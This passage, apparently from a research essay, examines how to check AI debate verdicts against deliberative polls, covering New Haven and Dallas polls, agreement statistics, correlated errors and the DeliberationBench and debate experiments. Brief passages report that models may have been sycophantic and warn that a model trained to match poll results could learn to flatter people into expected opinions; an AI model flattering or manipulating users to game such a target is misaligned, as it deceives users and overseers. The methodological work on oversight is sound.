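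Participants also came to like their opponents more. On a scale from cold to warm, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The comparison group's ratings stayed near 20. This warming complicates the use of deliberation as a reference standard, because some Republicans may have turned against the refugee proposal out of fondness for people who opposed it.

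Some of the effects faded, but others lasted more than a year. Comparing the groups can't separate the effect of the information from that of the discussion, because the comparison group had neither.

### Information or discussion?

Fishkin and colleagues argue that people need to talk with others to reach a considered view. They report that earlier deliberative polls that separated the parts of the process found little or no change among people who only received information, and that partisans given unwelcome facts may even hold their views more firmly. Having to give reasons to others should make people care more about being accurate, they argue, citing the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people reason more to be accurate and less to defend a side when they expect to justify their judgments. The judge of an AI debate, reading alone, usually doesn't expect to have to justify the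 verdict.

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, tracked the attitudes of jurors in an Australian citizens' jury on an environmental issue. Their attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer call the first phase "deliberation within", meaning that jurors weighed the issue privately before they debated it. They suggest that theorists of democracy have paid too much attention to talk.

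A single jury can't show whether information or discussion changed jurors' minds, partly because the information came first. If two arguments would have changed a juror's mind and she read both in the information phase, hearing them again in discussion would have no further effect, even if discussion alone would have changed her mind just as much. Separating the two causes would require a comparison between people who discuss an issue and similar people who have the same papers but don't discuss it.

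*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a deliberative poll that came close to this, held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The researchers invited people from an initial sample of 1,032, and 133 came. Participants considered whether to expand the regional airport and whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses. Everyone who said they would attend received briefing materials on both issues. On Saturday morning, eight small groups discussed the airport while eight others discussed tax sharing, and in the afternoon they swapped. They all returned to both issues on Sunday.

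Participants answered the same questions before the weekend, at midday on Saturday and at the end. All had received the same papers, but only a randomly chosen half had attended a formal session on tax sharing by the midday survey.

Farrar and colleagues scored opinion on tax sharing from −1, for complete local control, to 1, for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing. By midday, the half of participants that had discussed tax sharing had moved by 0.313 towards it, while the other half had barely moved (−0.012). The second half then moved by 0.318 after its own afternoon session and Sunday's. The two halves finished almost level, at 0.250 and 0.232. The sessions accounted for most of the change on this issue.

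Opinion on the airport followed a different pattern. On a scale from −1, for ending passenger flights, to 1, for expanding them, average opinion fell from 0.540 to 0.415 by midday on Saturday and then hardly changed. It fell by 0.168 in the half that had discussed the airport and by 0.085 in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the change therefore seems to have happened before any formal session on the airport. Farrar and colleagues suspect that people had been talking about it with family, friends and colleagues, so information alone may not explain even this early change.

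The tax result also does not prove that discussion matters more than information. The formal sessions combined small-group talk with questions to experts, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Before the weekend, those who would discuss tax sharing first answered 24% of the factual questions about it correctly, and by midday they answered 64%. The others, who had only been sent the papers, rose from 27% to 34%, and perhaps many had not read them closely. The experiment therefore compares receiving a briefing with spending a morning on the subject. This difference may also explain why the Australian jurors, whose information phase was part of the jury's proceedings, changed so much before their discussion began.

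Farrar and colleagues think the two issues differed mainly because the airport was already familiar. The area's largest daily newspaper had run 74 articles about it in the previous year, but had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. This is only a reasonable guess, since they compared just two issues. If it is right, attitudes on a familiar subject such as the voting age may change little over a weekend. That would be hard to interpret, because people who have heard the arguments for years could already be close to their full-consideration attitudes or stuck far from them.

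Critics and defenders of discussion draw opposite lessons. A post on the blog Equality by Lot, *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), uses Goodin and Niemeyer's jury to argue for giving people balanced evidence and discouraging them from conferring. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independence, and people who must reach a joint conclusion can spread one another's mistakes. Niemeyer's later work, *How Deliberation Happens*, instead endorses the view that people reason badly alone but not in groups. The post is right about the statistics, since the 523 final answers in Dallas came from about 40 groups and so are worth fewer than 523 independent opinions. But independence doesn't help people who are mostly wrong, and on tax sharing most people had little idea of the facts until they talked with others and the experts.

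### A shared sense of the options

The New Haven poll also measured something that matters when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the options are to keep the voting age at 18, lower it to 16 for local elections only, or lower it to 16 for all elections. A third of people rank them in that order. Another third prefer local elections only, then all elections, then no change. The rest want votes at 16 in all elections but dislike half measures, so their second choice is no change. Two-thirds then prefer no change to the local option, two-thirds prefer the local option to the full one, and two-thirds prefer the full option to no change. Every option loses to another, so there is no majority view to compare a verdict with.

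This cannot happen if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. That means the options can be lined up so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. In the example, the people who dislike half measures break the pattern. Real groups rarely fit it perfectly, so Farrar and colleagues measure how close they come:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of people and m is the size of the largest subset whose preferences are single-peaked along the same line. S rose from 0.52 before the weekend to 0.80 after it on tax sharing, but only from 0.77 to 0.81 on the airport. As with opinions, most of the rise on tax sharing came while people were working on that issue.

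People in a group with a higher score may still disagree about what to do, but they share a clearer picture of how the options relate. On a question with several possible answers, a deliberative poll is therefore more likely than a set of quick verdicts to produce a majority view.

### Does thinking alone correct bias?

A researcher who can't afford a weekend event like the one in Dallas might instead ask judges to think harder. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether thinking harder stops the order of cases from affecting people's judgments. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, a person can save five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from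 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

Participants gave flipping the switch an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after pushing the hiker. When the switch came first, 24% rated the two actions the same, compared with 45% when the hiker came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, including those who specialised in ethics and those who said they had held a stable opinion for some time. Wording had an even larger effect in a separate puzzle about risky rescue programmes, where 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths and 32% when the same outcomes were described as lives saved.

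Instructions to reflect doubled the median time on the first boxcar puzzle from 49 to 98 seconds and made participants less likely to rate the two acts the same (39% against 54%). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of presentation order. A judge who revises her verdict on the voting age after being told to reflect may likewise be just as swayed by which side she heard first.

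The experiment is weaker evidence about a weekend of structured reflection. An extra 49 seconds is far shorter than the debate whose verdict the researcher wants to check, and the participants had no new facts and nobody to argue with. A person who writes out both cases and returns to them a day later might still overcome the order effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman expected that enough expertise would protect people from the effect, and were surprised to find no evidence that it did.

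Until someone tests the longer version, a researcher should check for order effects in the reference. Half the participants, chosen at random, could read the case for a voting age of 16 first, while the other half read the case for 18 first. If the two groups' considered answers still differ by more than chance would explain, the order is affecting the reference as well as the verdict, and the researcher can at least report by how much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training people with feedback, or changing how a choice is presented, may reduce bias more effectively than asking them to reflect. Feedback requires known answers, so for a question such as the voting age, only changing the presentation is readily available.

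## How to compare quick verdicts with deliberated views

A proper check of AI debate against deliberation would use both processes on the same questions, with the same population, at the same time. The researcher would then have to work out how much of any disagreement comes from the debate and how much from faults in the deliberation. Rahman and colleagues surveyed judges before and after AI debates, and Fishkin and colleagues surveyed voters before and after a weekend of deliberating in Dallas. Comparing those two studies can't validate debate, because they asked different people different questions.

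### Running the study

With the voting age as one of several policy questions, the study could run like this.

1. The researcher words each question once and never changes it. Participants rate lowering the voting age to 16 from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), then choose between 16 and 18.
2. She draws a random sample of adults. Everyone answers in private and reports their confidence from 0 to 100.
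3. She assigns each person by lottery to one of four groups: no treatment, a short AI debate, extended deliberation, or the debate followed by deliberation.
4. The debate groups spend about ten minutes reading a debate. The deliberation groups spend a weekend on the same question.
5. Everyone answers the original questions again in private. People who read a debate answer straight afterwards, and answer once more when the weekend ends.

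A study can ask judges which answer they believe, as Rahman and colleagues did, or which system gave the most true, useful information, as Irving and colleagues suggested. It should ask both, because the two judgments can differ on a value question. A woman may find that the system defending 18 made the more useful points and still favour 16. Her own opinion is easier to compare with a deliberated view, but her choice of winner is what would train the model in Irving and colleagues' design. If the two often differ, part of the mismatch between quick verdicts and deliberated views is not due to haste.

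Changes in the untreated group reflect that week's news and the effect of having already thought about the questions once. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI system about travel, which also accounts for the effect of talking to an AI at all. If the budget allows a fifth group, its members could hear a single AI system argue one side. Rahman and colleagues ran sessions of this kind. When judges started with the right answer and the AI argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of their final answers were right. If a one-sided case moved opinion on the voting age as far as a debate did, the researcher would have reason to doubt that the contest between debaters had any effect.

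Each judge could read one debate or several. Carro and colleagues gave each of their 507 human participants a single debate so that one debate couldn't affect how people judged the next, but this design needs many more people. Rahman and colleagues' judges averaged 8.8 debates each. Carro and colleagues also arranged for about half of their judges to start with a correct belief and half with a mistaken one, which let them measure persuasion in both directions. In a study of the voting age, the researcher could recruit equal numbers of people who initially support and oppose setting it at 16. Because the second speaker had an advantage in their earlier work, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and also ran every debate with the arguments in the opposite order.

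Some people assigned by lottery to the deliberation weekend will not attend. The researcher should survey them anyway and count them in that group, because the lottery makes the groups alike only if everyone stays in the group they were assigned. Adjusting afterwards for who took part is harder.

### The same people or separate groups

If the same people give a quick verdict after reading the debate and then deliberate, the researcher can count how many changed their minds. But their two answers are not independent. A teacher who picked 18 on Friday evening may stick to it on Sunday to avoid contradicting herself, and she brings the debate's arguments into the discussion. If the debate misled her, both answers may contain the same mistake, so this comparison will tend to overstate how often quick verdicts match deliberated views.

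Comparing the debate-only group with the deliberation-only group avoids this, but the researcher can then compare only overall results. Suppose 60% of each group favours 16 and 40% favours 18. If the same people could go through each process with no memory of the other, anywhere from 20% to 100% of them might give the same answer both times. At 20%, everyone who chose 18 after the debate would choose 16 after deliberating, and an equal number would do the reverse, so the overall result would still be 60% both times.

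With four groups, the researcher can use each comparison to check the other. If people who deliberated after a debate end with the same spread of opinion as those who only deliberated, the debate probably had little lasting influence, and the paired answers are easier to trust. If the two spreads differ, the debate either added something that was missing from the weekend or left an impression that discussion didn't correct.

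### Final opinions or net shifts

Suppose average support for a voting age of 16 starts at 4.0 in every group and finishes at 4.1 in the untreated group, 4.6 after the debate and 5.8 after deliberation. The debate and deliberation groups end on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, so their final opinions conflict. But after subtracting the untreated group's change, the net shifts are 0.5 for the debate and 1.7 for deliberation, so both processes increased support, the debate by less.

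Final opinions can also make two processes look more alike than they are. Support for making election day a holiday might start at 8.0 and finish at 8.2 after a debate and 7.8 after deliberation. The final averages are close, but average support moved in opposite directions. Popular proposals mostly stay popular whatever people read, so across many questions the final averages would correlate strongly even if debates shifted opinion at random. Net shifts subtract the starting average, which is why Hewitt and colleagues use them to compare conversations with AI systems against past deliberative polls.

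But net shifts hide changes that cancel out. In Rahman and colleagues' study, for example, accuracy rose seven points among judges who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, but those judges went from wrong to right in 15.5% of debates and from right to wrong in 8.6%. On a value question, nobody could label the changes as gains or losses, but the researcher should still report how many people moved each way. If the purpose is to decide whether to train a model on a verdict, the final answer matters most, because the developer would reward the verdict itself rather than how much the judge's view had changed.

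### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of people who give the same answer after both processes. Suppose that, of 100 people who read the debate and then deliberated, 70 favour 16 after the debate, 60 favour it after the weekend, and 74 give the same answer both times, so raw agreement is 0.74. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If the two answers were unrelated, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of people would choose 16 twice and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 would choose 18 twice, for an expected agreement of 0.54.

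The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. As *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) explains, he wanted to measure only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa (κ) is 1 when everyone agrees, 0 when agreement equals what chance would produce, and negative when agreement is worse than chance. In the example, κ is (0.74 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.43.

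Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 95% favour 16 after each process and 92% answer the same way twice, expected agreement is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which tests agreement measures on a million possible two-by-two tables, criticises kappa for understating agreement in such cases. If everyone gives the same answer both times, the formula divides by zero. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), kappa can never be high for two classifiers whose accuracies are very different. A similar limit applies when the split of opinion differs between the two processes. If 70 of 100 people favour 16 on one occasion and 60 on the other, at least ten must have changed their answer, so kappa cannot exceed 0.78. The researcher should publish the full table of answers so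 that readers can see how they produced the kappa value.

With many questions, a researcher can correlate the net shift in opinion after each debate with the net shift after deliberation on the same question. A correlation near 1 means that the proposals that gained the most support after debates also gained the most after deliberation, but not that the shifts were equal. The correlation would be exactly 1 if every debate moved opinion a quarter as far as deliberation did, or if every debate shift were one point lower than the deliberation's, even on questions where that difference reversed the direction. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, also reject correlation as a measure of agreement. The researcher should therefore also report the average difference between the shifts and how often they were in the same direction.

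### Why a smaller party gap is ambiguous

The party gap, the distance between the average opinions of two parties' supporters, narrowed on most of the divisive proposals in Dallas. This does not necessarily make narrowing a sign of good reflection, or its absence a reason to mark down a debate.

Suppose one party's supporters start at an average of 7 on the voting age and the other's at 4. After a debate they average 7.5 and 3.5, so the gap has grown from 3 to 4. After a weekend of deliberation they average 5.5 and 5, so the gap is only 0.5. If their full-consideration attitudes averaged 8 and 3, the debate moved both groups closer to what they would finally endorse, and the deliberation moved both further away.

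A gap between parties can shrink because people discover that they were wrong about a policy's effects, but also because they have grown to like their opponents, are confused and retreat to the middle of the scale, or belong to a party whose members dislike arguing. It can widen when people first learn what a policy would do and see how badly it fits their values. To tell these causes apart, the researcher could test participants' factual knowledge, ask for their reasons, and survey them again some weeks later. If the gap shrank because people were being polite, it should reopen once they are back with their friends.

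### When the deliberation is sometimes wrong

All these measures compare a verdict with a deliberated view, and either may be mistaken. For the calculation, call an answer right if it is on the same side as the person's full-consideration attitude, and assume there are only two possible answers. Let q be the probability that the quick verdict is right and r the probability that the deliberated view is right. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability qr and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)(1 − r). With two possible answers, two wrong ones always match, so:

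agreement = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

Geirhos and colleagues use the same formula for the agreement to expect from two independent observers. If q and r are both 0.8, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A researcher who assumed that deliberation is always right would conclude that the verdict was right 68% of the time, when it was right 80% of the time. Even a perfect verdict would agree with this deliberation only 80% of the time. Two deliberations of this quality, with independent errors, would agree with each other only 68% of the time, so a debate that scored 0.68 would match the deliberated view as often as a second deliberation would.

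An error rate of 20% is not especially pessimistic. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023), Foody cites disagreement rates of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing among experts who were labelling reference data on matters of fact.

If the researcher knew r, she could correct for it by rearranging the formula:

q = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

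*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two corrections of this kind for medical tests. Both require knowing how accurate the reference standard is. Nobody knows r for the voting age, and the corrected estimate of the verdict's accuracy depends heavily on it. With an observed agreement of 0.68, a lower r implies a more accurate verdict. The verdict would have been right 95% of the time if r is 0.7, 80% if r is 0.8, and about 73% if r is 0.9.

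Kappa doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 16 is the right answer for everybody, and each process leads 80% of people to it, with independent errors. Expected agreement is then 0.68, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0. If 16 is right for half the people and 18 for the other half, answers split evenly after each process, so expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.36. The processes are equally accurate in both cases. A low kappa on a value question could therefore mean that the verdicts are poor, or only that most people would end up on the same side.

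### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. Debaters and briefing writers may rely on the same flawed study, and a judge's prejudice can survive both ten minutes of reading and a weekend of talk. Let e be the share of cases in which both answers are wrong. Whatever the relation between the errors:

agreement = q + r − 1 + 2e

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) uses an equivalent identity to work out when agreement between computer models is a good guide to a model's accuracy. In its example, two models each classify two of four items correctly. They agree on two items, one that both get right and one that both get wrong, so half of their agreement is shared error.

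Suppose the deliberated view is right 80% of the time and agrees with the verdict 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the only value of q that fits is 1.0, a debate that never misleads anyone. If every deliberation error is also a debate error, e is 0.2 and q is only 0.6. Out of 100 people, the possibilities include these:

| Relation between the errors | Both right | Both wrong | Only the deliberated view right | Only the verdict right | Verdicts right in total |
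|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Half of deliberation errors shared | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| All deliberation errors shared | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

The researcher sees 80 matches and 20 mismatches in every row, so she cannot tell from the agreement figure alone whether the debate is never wrong or wrong 40% of the time.

Shared errors can also make medical tests look more accurate than they are. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 96% when its errors are moderately correlated with those of the reference test. Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and compared it with a reference that was right 70% of the time. The classifier repeated all of the reference's errors, so the two would therefore agree in 80% of cases.

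AI systems share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the results overrated models less accurate than the marker and underrated more accurate ones. Using deliberation as the standard for debate could distort the results in the same way, by giving high scores to debates that repeat its mistakes and marking down those that avoid them.

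A panel of AI judges would not necessarily provide independent opinions either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of AI judges from different companies are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

If the debaters and the deliberating groups use the same sources, they are likely to make the same mistakes, but if they use different sources, a mismatch may reflect only what each happened to read. The researcher could give half of the deliberating groups a briefing built on the debaters' sources and the other half a briefing that a separate team compiled from scratch. If the groups with the debaters' sources agree with the debate verdicts much more often, the shared material explains some of that agreement.

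She could also settle for comparing two debate formats. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that it may be enough to know that one format is reliably better than another. If errors are independent and r is 0.8, a format that is right 80% of the time agrees with deliberation in 68% of cases, and one that is right 70% of the time agrees in 62%. The better format still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from ten points to six. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found in simulations that estimates of such differences between tests are often only mildly biased. Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. A debate format that drew on the deliberation's briefing booklet could therefore score higher just because it shared the deliberation's errors.

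A third measurement, such as structured individual reflection some weeks later, may help. The typhoid paper recommends combining several tests into one composite standard. In its example, the test's true detection rate was 80%, but the composite put it at 52.5% when errors were independent and between 53.2% and 75.4% when they were correlated, depending on which of the other tests shared the errors and how strongly. A composite standard therefore doesn't remove the problem. A latent class model instead treats the truth as unobserved and infers it from the pattern of results across several tests. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* examines versions that allow for dependence between tests. These models need assumptions about how the errors are related, and if the debate, the weekend and the later reflection all share one bias, their agreement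 won't reveal it.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Correlations of net shifts have a further problem, because each shift is an average over a limited number of people. The reliability of a set of shifts is the share of its variation across questions that is real and not sampling noise. If the noise in the debate results is unrelated to the noise in the deliberation results, it doesn't make the two sets rise and fall together. It does spread each set out, and a correlation is the joint variation divided by the two spreads. Therefore:

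observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of debate shifts × reliability of deliberation shifts)

If the true correlation between quick verdicts and deliberated views is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.44, which looks weak even though the underlying relationship is strong. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only about 0.55.

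More participants per question would make the measured shifts in opinion more reliable. Suppose the true shifts vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and individuals' changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 people per question, half of the variance in the measured shifts is noise, so their reliability is 0.5. With 400 people, it rises to 0.8. Deliberation needs more people than this calculation suggests, because members of a small group influence one another.

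More questions would give a more precise estimate of the correlation, though they would not make the shifts more reliable. If the questions are independent, an observed correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true correlation of about −0.2 to 0.8 with 12 questions, and about 0.2 to 0.6 with 65. Spending a weekend on one question gives a better deliberated view of that question but a much worse estimate of the correlation, so a researcher who wants both needs many weekends.

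Noise can also raise a correlation if both sets of shifts share it. Suppose that, by chance, the untreated group's support for a voting age of 16 falls by half a point. Subtracting that change adds half a point to both the debate's net shift and the deliberation's. If this happens on many questions, the two processes will seem to move together even if they don't. The researcher can avoid this by splitting the untreated group at random and using one half for each process.

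### Reading a mismatch

Suppose 65% of the debate-only group favour a voting age of 18, 58% of the deliberation-only group favour 16, and the difference is too large to be chance. The debate may have misled the first group, but there are other possible explanations, and each needs a different check.

| Possible explanation | Extra measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict was poor | Repeat the debate with the order reversed and with new debaters | Judges' verdicts depend on who spoke last or who argued |
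| The deliberation was poor | Repeat the weekend with new groups and moderators | Similar people reach different answers |
| People had different information | Test everyone on the same facts, and give a further group both the transcript and the briefing | The mismatch shrinks among people who know the same facts |
| The groups contained different people | Compare first-survey answers, including those of people who dropped out | The groups already differed before either process |
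| The debate raised a sound point that the deliberation missed | Have independent experts check the point, then put it to people who deliberated | It survives checking, and they change their minds |

Simple scoring works worst for the last of these, because it would count the debate's best contribution as an error. Suppose the system defending 18 made a point that nobody raised during the weekend: under an existing law, anyone on the electoral roll can be called for jury service, so lowering the voting age would put sixteen-year-olds on juries. The researcher first asks lawyers whether this is true. If it is false, the verdict rested on a mistake. If it is true, she gives a random half of the people who deliberated a plain summary of the point and the best reply to it. The other half read a text of the same length about something participants had already discussed that weekend. If only those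 who read about juries move towards 18, and they still hold that view a month later, the deliberation had missed something that mattered to them. If they understand the point and still favour 16, they may give it less weight than the debate's judges did.

If 58% of the group that read the debate and then deliberated also finish in favour of 16, discussion undid the debate's influence. This is evidence against the verdict, although group members can talk each other out of a good argument as well as a bad one. If the group finishes nearer to the debate-only group, either the argument held up under discussion or people kept their first impression, and the lawyers' check helps to tell which.

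A related question can show whether a judge took in an argument or only picked a side. After some of their debates, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy on these claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the rise was not statistically significant. After a debate on the voting age, the researcher might ask whether sixteen-year-olds should be able to stand for the local council. A judge who accepted a general argument about maturity should usually apply it there too.

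When a debate verdict and a deliberated view disagree, several explanations may be true at once, and a researcher who likes debate could always find a flaw in a weekend of deliberation that contradicted it. Before she sees any verdicts, she should therefore decide which checks to run and what results would count against each process. She should also run the same checks on some of the questions where the debate and the deliberation agree, since both may have made the same error.

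## What comparisons between AI influence and deliberation have found

The existing study closest to the one just outlined is *DeliberationBench*, which Hewitt and colleagues built to test whether a short conversation with an AI system moves average opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll. It used ordinary conversations rather than debates, and the experiments on AI debate include no extended deliberation.

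### Ten-minute conversations and weekend deliberations

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held between 2019 and 2023. Three of the polls, America in One Room and two later ones under the same name, supplied 29 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules. The other 36 came from a 2023 forum on how AI chatbots should behave, such as whether they should have romantic conversations with users.

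1. 4,088 Americans, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, mostly from strong opposition to strong support.
2. A lottery gave each person one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants didn't know which one they had.
3. About three-quarters of them discussed their topic with the model. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel.
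4. Everyone rated the same proposals again.

The models had no instructions to persuade anyone or take a side. In the policy conversations, their only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker, and a suggested opening message asked them to act as a discussion partner. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, about as long as a session in Rahman and colleagues' debate experiment, and the average participant sent 6.6 messages.

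About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Both averages include movement in either direction, including the small differences that appear whenever people answer a question twice, so they overstate the models' influence.

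Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the US policy proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). It also held within groups defined by party and by starting opinion. In the control group, there was no significant association for either set of proposals (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

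The control group helps rule out the explanation that popular proposals had more room to fall than to rise, both in the polls and after the conversations. If that were the reason, the same pattern should have appeared in the control group, whose members talked about travel and also answered twice.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The control group was only a third the size of the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and an association would be harder to detect. An association can be significant in one group and not in the other even when it is equally strong in both. Comparing the two associations directly would be a better test.

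Hewitt and colleagues call the overall match "strong evidence", which seems generous. A p-value indicates how surprising an association would be if only chance were at work, not how close the match is. The 65 proposals also cover fewer than 65 separate issues, since three of them are about ranked-choice voting (where voters rank candidates by preference) and differ only in whether it would apply to local, state or congressional elections. However, random error in both the polls and the conversations probably makes the measured association weaker than the real one.

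Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences between the six models' effects on opinion after correcting for the number of topics tested. Ratings of the conversations varied much more by model. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these qualities. How much people like an AI system's arguments may therefore be a poor guide to how those arguments affect their opinions.

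### Similar averages, different spreads

After the conversations, the standard deviation of opinion, a measure of its spread, rose by 0.11 on the US policy proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

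Both results are less certain than the main one. The rise in spread was significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so talking about the topic may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues also hadn't planned the party comparison in advance.

If the difference is real, it limits what we can infer from matching net shifts. Suppose two people rate lowering the voting age at 3 and 7, for an average of 5. After a weekend of deliberation they are at 4.5 and 6.5, and after a conversation with an AI system they would have been at 3 and 8. Both averages are 5.5, so the net shifts match. But deliberation moved the first person and the AI conversation would not have, and the two processes would have moved the second person in opposite directions. A researcher who inferred from the averages that a quick process brings individual people to the views they would hold after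 deliberating would be wrong about both of them.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. It may also matter that a private conversation includes nobody from the other party. A participant in a deliberative poll spends a weekend with about a dozen strangers, some of whom disagree with her, and may grow to like them. An AI debate always includes an opponent, but she is unlikely to get to know that opponent socially. Debates could therefore affect spread as either private AI conversations or deliberative polls do. Since a narrower spread doesn't prove good reflection, neither result would settle which process was better.

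### What the benchmark leaves open

*DeliberationBench* tests one-on-one conversations with AI, not debates between AI systems. The participant chose what to ask, and no second system corrected the model's mistakes. If the model leaned towards a voting age of 16, that could bias the whole conversation. In a debate, one system has to argue for 18 whatever it would otherwise say. This might offset the bias and bring the result closer to that of a balanced deliberation, or it might give a weak position more attention than a panel of experts would. We can't determine which from these conversations.

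The participants and the years also differed. Some comparisons set 523 voters who met in Dallas in 2019 against Prolific users who talked to models released in 2025. Hewitt and colleagues left out many questions, including those on immigration, because the facts had changed since the polls, and they expect that many of the questions they kept will soon need new polls. Polls about AI become outdated especially fast. When the 2023 forum met, the public had had little time to get used to chatbots.

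Hewitt and colleagues also measured shifts, not verdicts, and nobody asked participants to pick a winner.

Hewitt and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a training target. Two processes can move opinion in the same direction by different means, and an AI system might sometimes influence people for the better where a poll would not. A model rewarded for reproducing the polls' results could learn to flatter people into the expected opinions and still score highly. The same problem would arise with debaters rewarded for verdicts that match past deliberations. A deliberated view is more useful for checking a debate system after training than for training it.

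Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each case in which an AI system and a poll move opinion in opposite directions, with particular suspicion if the difference would benefit the company that made the model. For example, one of their proposals is that chatbots should use data such as a user's online activity to personalise conversations. If a company's chatbot raised support for this after a poll had lowered it, few people would assume the company had acted in good faith. They add that experts must choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, that all their data are American, and that people outside the Western liberal tradition may not share the ideal behind deliberative polling.

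### Debates with known answers

Experiments on factual questions show more clearly what the debate format contributes, because they compare debate with advice from a single AI system. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who doubted it. GPT-4o played both debaters, and the judge could question either of them over three rounds. In other sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time.

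In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues made a similar comparison using ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

| Claims | Format | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
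| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, while a single adviser did not. This is encouraging, particularly for judges who start with strong beliefs. In a later version of the COVID-19 paper that adds climate claims, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat the single adviser by 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

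Debate outperformed a single adviser partly because the adviser can make judges less accurate. Among judges who accepted the consensus on COVID-19, accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after a single adviser, but about half of that gap arose because the adviser lowered these judges' accuracy. Among judges who doubted the consensus, the gap was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance. In the science experiment, judges' final accuracy was still not far above chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the claims for that experiment themselves and did not have experts check them.

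Judges also remained too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and whether she was right. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after hearing a single adviser and 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than always reporting 50%. So the judges who feel surest about the voting age may not be the ones whose verdicts would stay the same after a weekend of deliberation.

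### When the judge is an AI system

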